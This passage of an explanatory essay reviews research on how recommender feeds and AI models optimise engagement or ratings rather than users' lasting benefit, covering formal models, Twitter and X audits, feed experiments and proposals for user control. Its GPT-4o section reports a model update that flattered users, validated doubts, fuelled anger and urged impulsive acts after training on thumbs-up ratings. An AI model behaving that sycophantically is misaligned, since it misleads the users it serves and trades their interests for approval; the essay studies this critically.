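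The platform sees only the middle column. If better videos had held her reflective self's interest for 19 videos instead of ten, and her impulsive self had played no part, her visits would have been just as long as in the row for 0.9, but her benefit would have been 38 instead of 11.

Compelling videos aren't always bad for her. Suppose the average value of a video rises steadily from 3 to 4 as the pull rises from 0 to 1. Her benefit then peaks at about 25, when she watches 12 videos. A platform that maximised viewing would push her to about 40 videos, where her benefit is zero.

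Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users, so the harm in their model comes from mistaken inference rather than greed. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is open to dispute. A nurse who plans at breakfast to watch lectures that evening, but chooses comedy after a long shift, may know better by then what would do her good. The model also holds users' tastes constant, so it leaves out addiction and value capture.

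### What happens to goods that the metric omits

A platform could respond by measuring more than viewing time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the improved metric still omits something people value.

In their example, the designer of a recommender cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer optimises only revenue and quality.

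Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and quality, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the metric can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and quality are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. A designer who checked on users only early on would have concluded that the metric worked well.

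Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions this happens with any metric that omits at least one valued attribute. More of each attribute must always be better, and all of them must draw on the same limited resources. Pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as it does when each further gain is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses. Finally, the system must optimise the metric as far as it will go. Total utility then eventually falls below any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. (The floor at zero limits the loss in the example.)

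Real platforms may not meet these conditions. They rarely optimise anything to the limit, and users who feel worse may leave, which gives a platform that wants revenue some reason to protect their well-being. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular feed has already passed the point at which it benefits users most.

The paper also shows that the designer can keep making improvements by regularly switching the metric to whatever matters most at the time, provided the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough. In the example, revenue and quality start in short supply, so they are the right targets until all four attributes are equal. To notice when that happens, the designer has to monitor diversity and well-being even while the metric leaves them out. The mathematics also assumes a single utility function, but different users of a real feed would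 want the metric to change at different times.

### Comparing engagement with what users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ in practice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

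Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm to those shown in chronological order, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and it made readers feel worse about that side. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, at least, that extra time was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

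Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only one moment. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. They asked 715 Americans about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people chose to follow tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed other values (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

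People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the highest weight, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total if all other engagement counted as much as a like. A platform might therefore make its feed fit users' values better just by giving replies less weight. Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested experimentally whether replies cause the mismatch.

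### Changing what a feed optimises

Researchers have to change the feed to find out what a different objective does to users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this without the platforms' help. Their browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept its normal feeds, and five other groups each got a new algorithm. One algorithm promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

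Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The study found no effect on their well-being.

These measures moved in different directions, so whether the new feeds were better depends on which measure one uses. The increase on X weakens the common assumption that platforms must lose users' time if they optimise for anything else. The effects were small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

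The experiment is weaker evidence about what users want, because researchers chose the objective. Someone who enjoys hostile political posts may have lost something she valued. That may be a fair exchange for a slightly calmer country, but the benefit is to society and not necessarily to her. The trade-off varied between algorithms. The algorithm that promoted compassion and demoted outrage reduced hostility without clearly lowering users' ratings of their experience, while adding news reduced hostility about as much but lowered the ratings.

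### The GPT-4o update

AI assistants learn partly from users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI found that these ratings can mislead, as watch time can, even though a user who clicks "thumbs up" is expressing an opinion.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers train such models with several reward signals, which score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

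OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and it released the new version based on the users' response. On the night of Sunday 27 April it adjusted the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

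Ratings were only one of several changes, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the sycophancy came from them. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when users' reactions looked good.

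Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations that might leave users less in charge of their own beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

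Like the patient satisfaction surveys, these ratings record how people felt about an exchange. If a man asks whether to leave his job, an answer that calls his plan brave may delight him. He rates the answer at the time and isn't asked again a year later, when he knows whether the advice was good.

### Training for lasting benefit

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google call this reliance on immediate approval "alignment myopia". They review evidence on how long-term use of AI affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, for example, AI made the doctors more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise, a loss that a rating taken in the first week would have missed.

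The same assistant can be good for one person and bad for another. Denton and colleagues report that AI companions can reduce loneliness in people who already have some friends, but that relying heavily on the companions can lead to dependence and withdrawal. A metric of lasting benefit based on the average effect would have the same fault as the average weight in the example of the thirty patients. Denton and colleagues don't blame training alone for these harms, and they review other people's research rather than test a new way to train a model.

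In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one assistant mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Companies would measure results such as regret and progress towards the user's goals days or weeks after a conversation. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

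The proposal addresses the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional. Its main technical difficulty is that later results are scarce and hard to trace to a cause. If the man who left his job is happier a year later, the assistant's advice may have had little to do with it. Users give millions of thumbs-up ratings, each tied to a particular conversation, so training tends to go back to relying on them.

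The optional mode may also miss the people who need it most, because someone who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to switch on a coach. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models made users more dependent on them and less willing to act in other people's interests. Those effects could make users even less likely to switch on the coach.

### Asking users and letting them adjust the feed

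A system that asks users what they want is the nearest equivalent to a doctor asking patients about their goals. Platforms already offer a few controls, such as a "not interested" button, but people seldom use them. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) suggests this is partly because the controls don't help people who feel that something is wrong with their feed but can't say what. These users are much like patients who haven't yet worked out what they want.

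Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may ask whether she wants to see fewer of them. It also asks when it can't determine whether a video fits a preference she has stated. It shows her summaries of what she has been watching, removes and adds videos, and imitates clicks so that YouTube's algorithm learns what she said she wanted.

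In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used the full extension and others used a version that left them to state their preferences and update the feed themselves. People with the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others, and 49.3% of the videos in their feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3%. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use. The trial was too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the difference in revisions is large enough to suggest that an adjustable feed does little good if users have to remember to adjust it.

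People also seem to like describing what they want in their own words. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd tried a recommender that accepted requests in ordinary language. On average, they rated their satisfaction with its suggestions 5.7, against 4.9 for a recommender based on engagement, and they didn't find it significantly more effort to use. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) gave ten people three increasingly detailed sets of controls for a feed on the social network Bluesky. The participants cared less about the number of controls than about being able to check what a change had done and correct it.

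These tools still lack a good decision aid's information about how each choice turned out for other people. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation can learn how many people in 100 survive each. A user who asks a tool for more science videos can see more of them, but she can't learn from it how people who changed their feeds in this way felt a month later, and hardly anyone has collected that information. Doctors also usually have no reason to prolong a consultation, whereas a platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay.

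### Letting users help choose the objective

Individual controls leave some problems unsolved, because one person's feed affects others and the company still decides which controls exist. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three ways a system can go wrong: its metric may not capture the goal, people may be unable to see what it is doing, or it may serve the wrong people's goals. A feed could maximise revenue perfectly and openly and still fail its users in the third way. LaCroix concludes that the people a system affects need ways to contest and reshape its objectives, and that better engineering can't replace these.

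Joint design would give users that role before the system is running. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, for example, researchers proposed the algorithms and expert judges chose among them. Users could also have been judges, and might have given more weight to how pleasant the feeds were to read.

A study of automated decisions shows why designers would need to talk with users as well as count their votes. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about systems that help set prison sentences, mortgage rates or insurance premiums, or help choose job applicants. Each person considered one kind of system and chose between pairs of goals that engineers find hard to achieve together.

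When participants had to choose between accuracy and fairness, 68% to 80% favoured accuracy, depending on the type of decision. But when they explained their answers, many treated an unfair result as an inaccurate one, so their preference for accuracy doesn't necessarily mean they cared little about bias. They also counted risks to privacy and openness to manipulation as forms of unfairness, while the formal metrics measure all of these separately. A system that scored well on the engineers' measure of accuracy could therefore seem inaccurate to them.

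Their priorities also depended on the decision. In hiring, 76% put fairness ahead of protecting the people whose data had trained the system, but for mortgages, 60% put protecting those people first. Applying the same priorities to all automated decisions would therefore have gone against the majority in one of these cases. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the survey's example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes. People might have accepted less bias if the example had been race.

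### When stated preferences mislead

Critics of these proposals can point out that what people say is not always a better guide than what they do. Milli and colleagues found evidence of this in their own data. They built an imaginary feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but it also favored the reader's own side. Hostility fell mainly because tweets attacking that side disappeared, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

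The result may have arisen partly because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more tweets from their own, but it added a goal that users hadn't asked for.

People may also describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for lectures and then skips every one may be weak-willed, or she may not enjoy lectures. A feed based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model would favour the lectures she asked for, while one based on engagement would favour whatever she actually watches, but neither method shows which explanation is true. An assistant or a feed could point out the mismatch and ask her about it, as a good doctor would with a patient who kept agreeing to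 a treatment but never turned up for it.

The thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o suggest that when people give feedback can matter as much as whether they give it through words or actions. A rating is a statement, but people give it within seconds, while reposting something on X is an action that tends to match people's values. A week after users watched a video or followed a piece of advice, a platform could ask a sample of them whether they were glad they had, then find out which clicks and ratings best predict the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a little extra information of this kind could help a platform distinguish videos that people value from those that only hold their attention. However, spending that week with the same feed or assistant may have changed what users are glad about.
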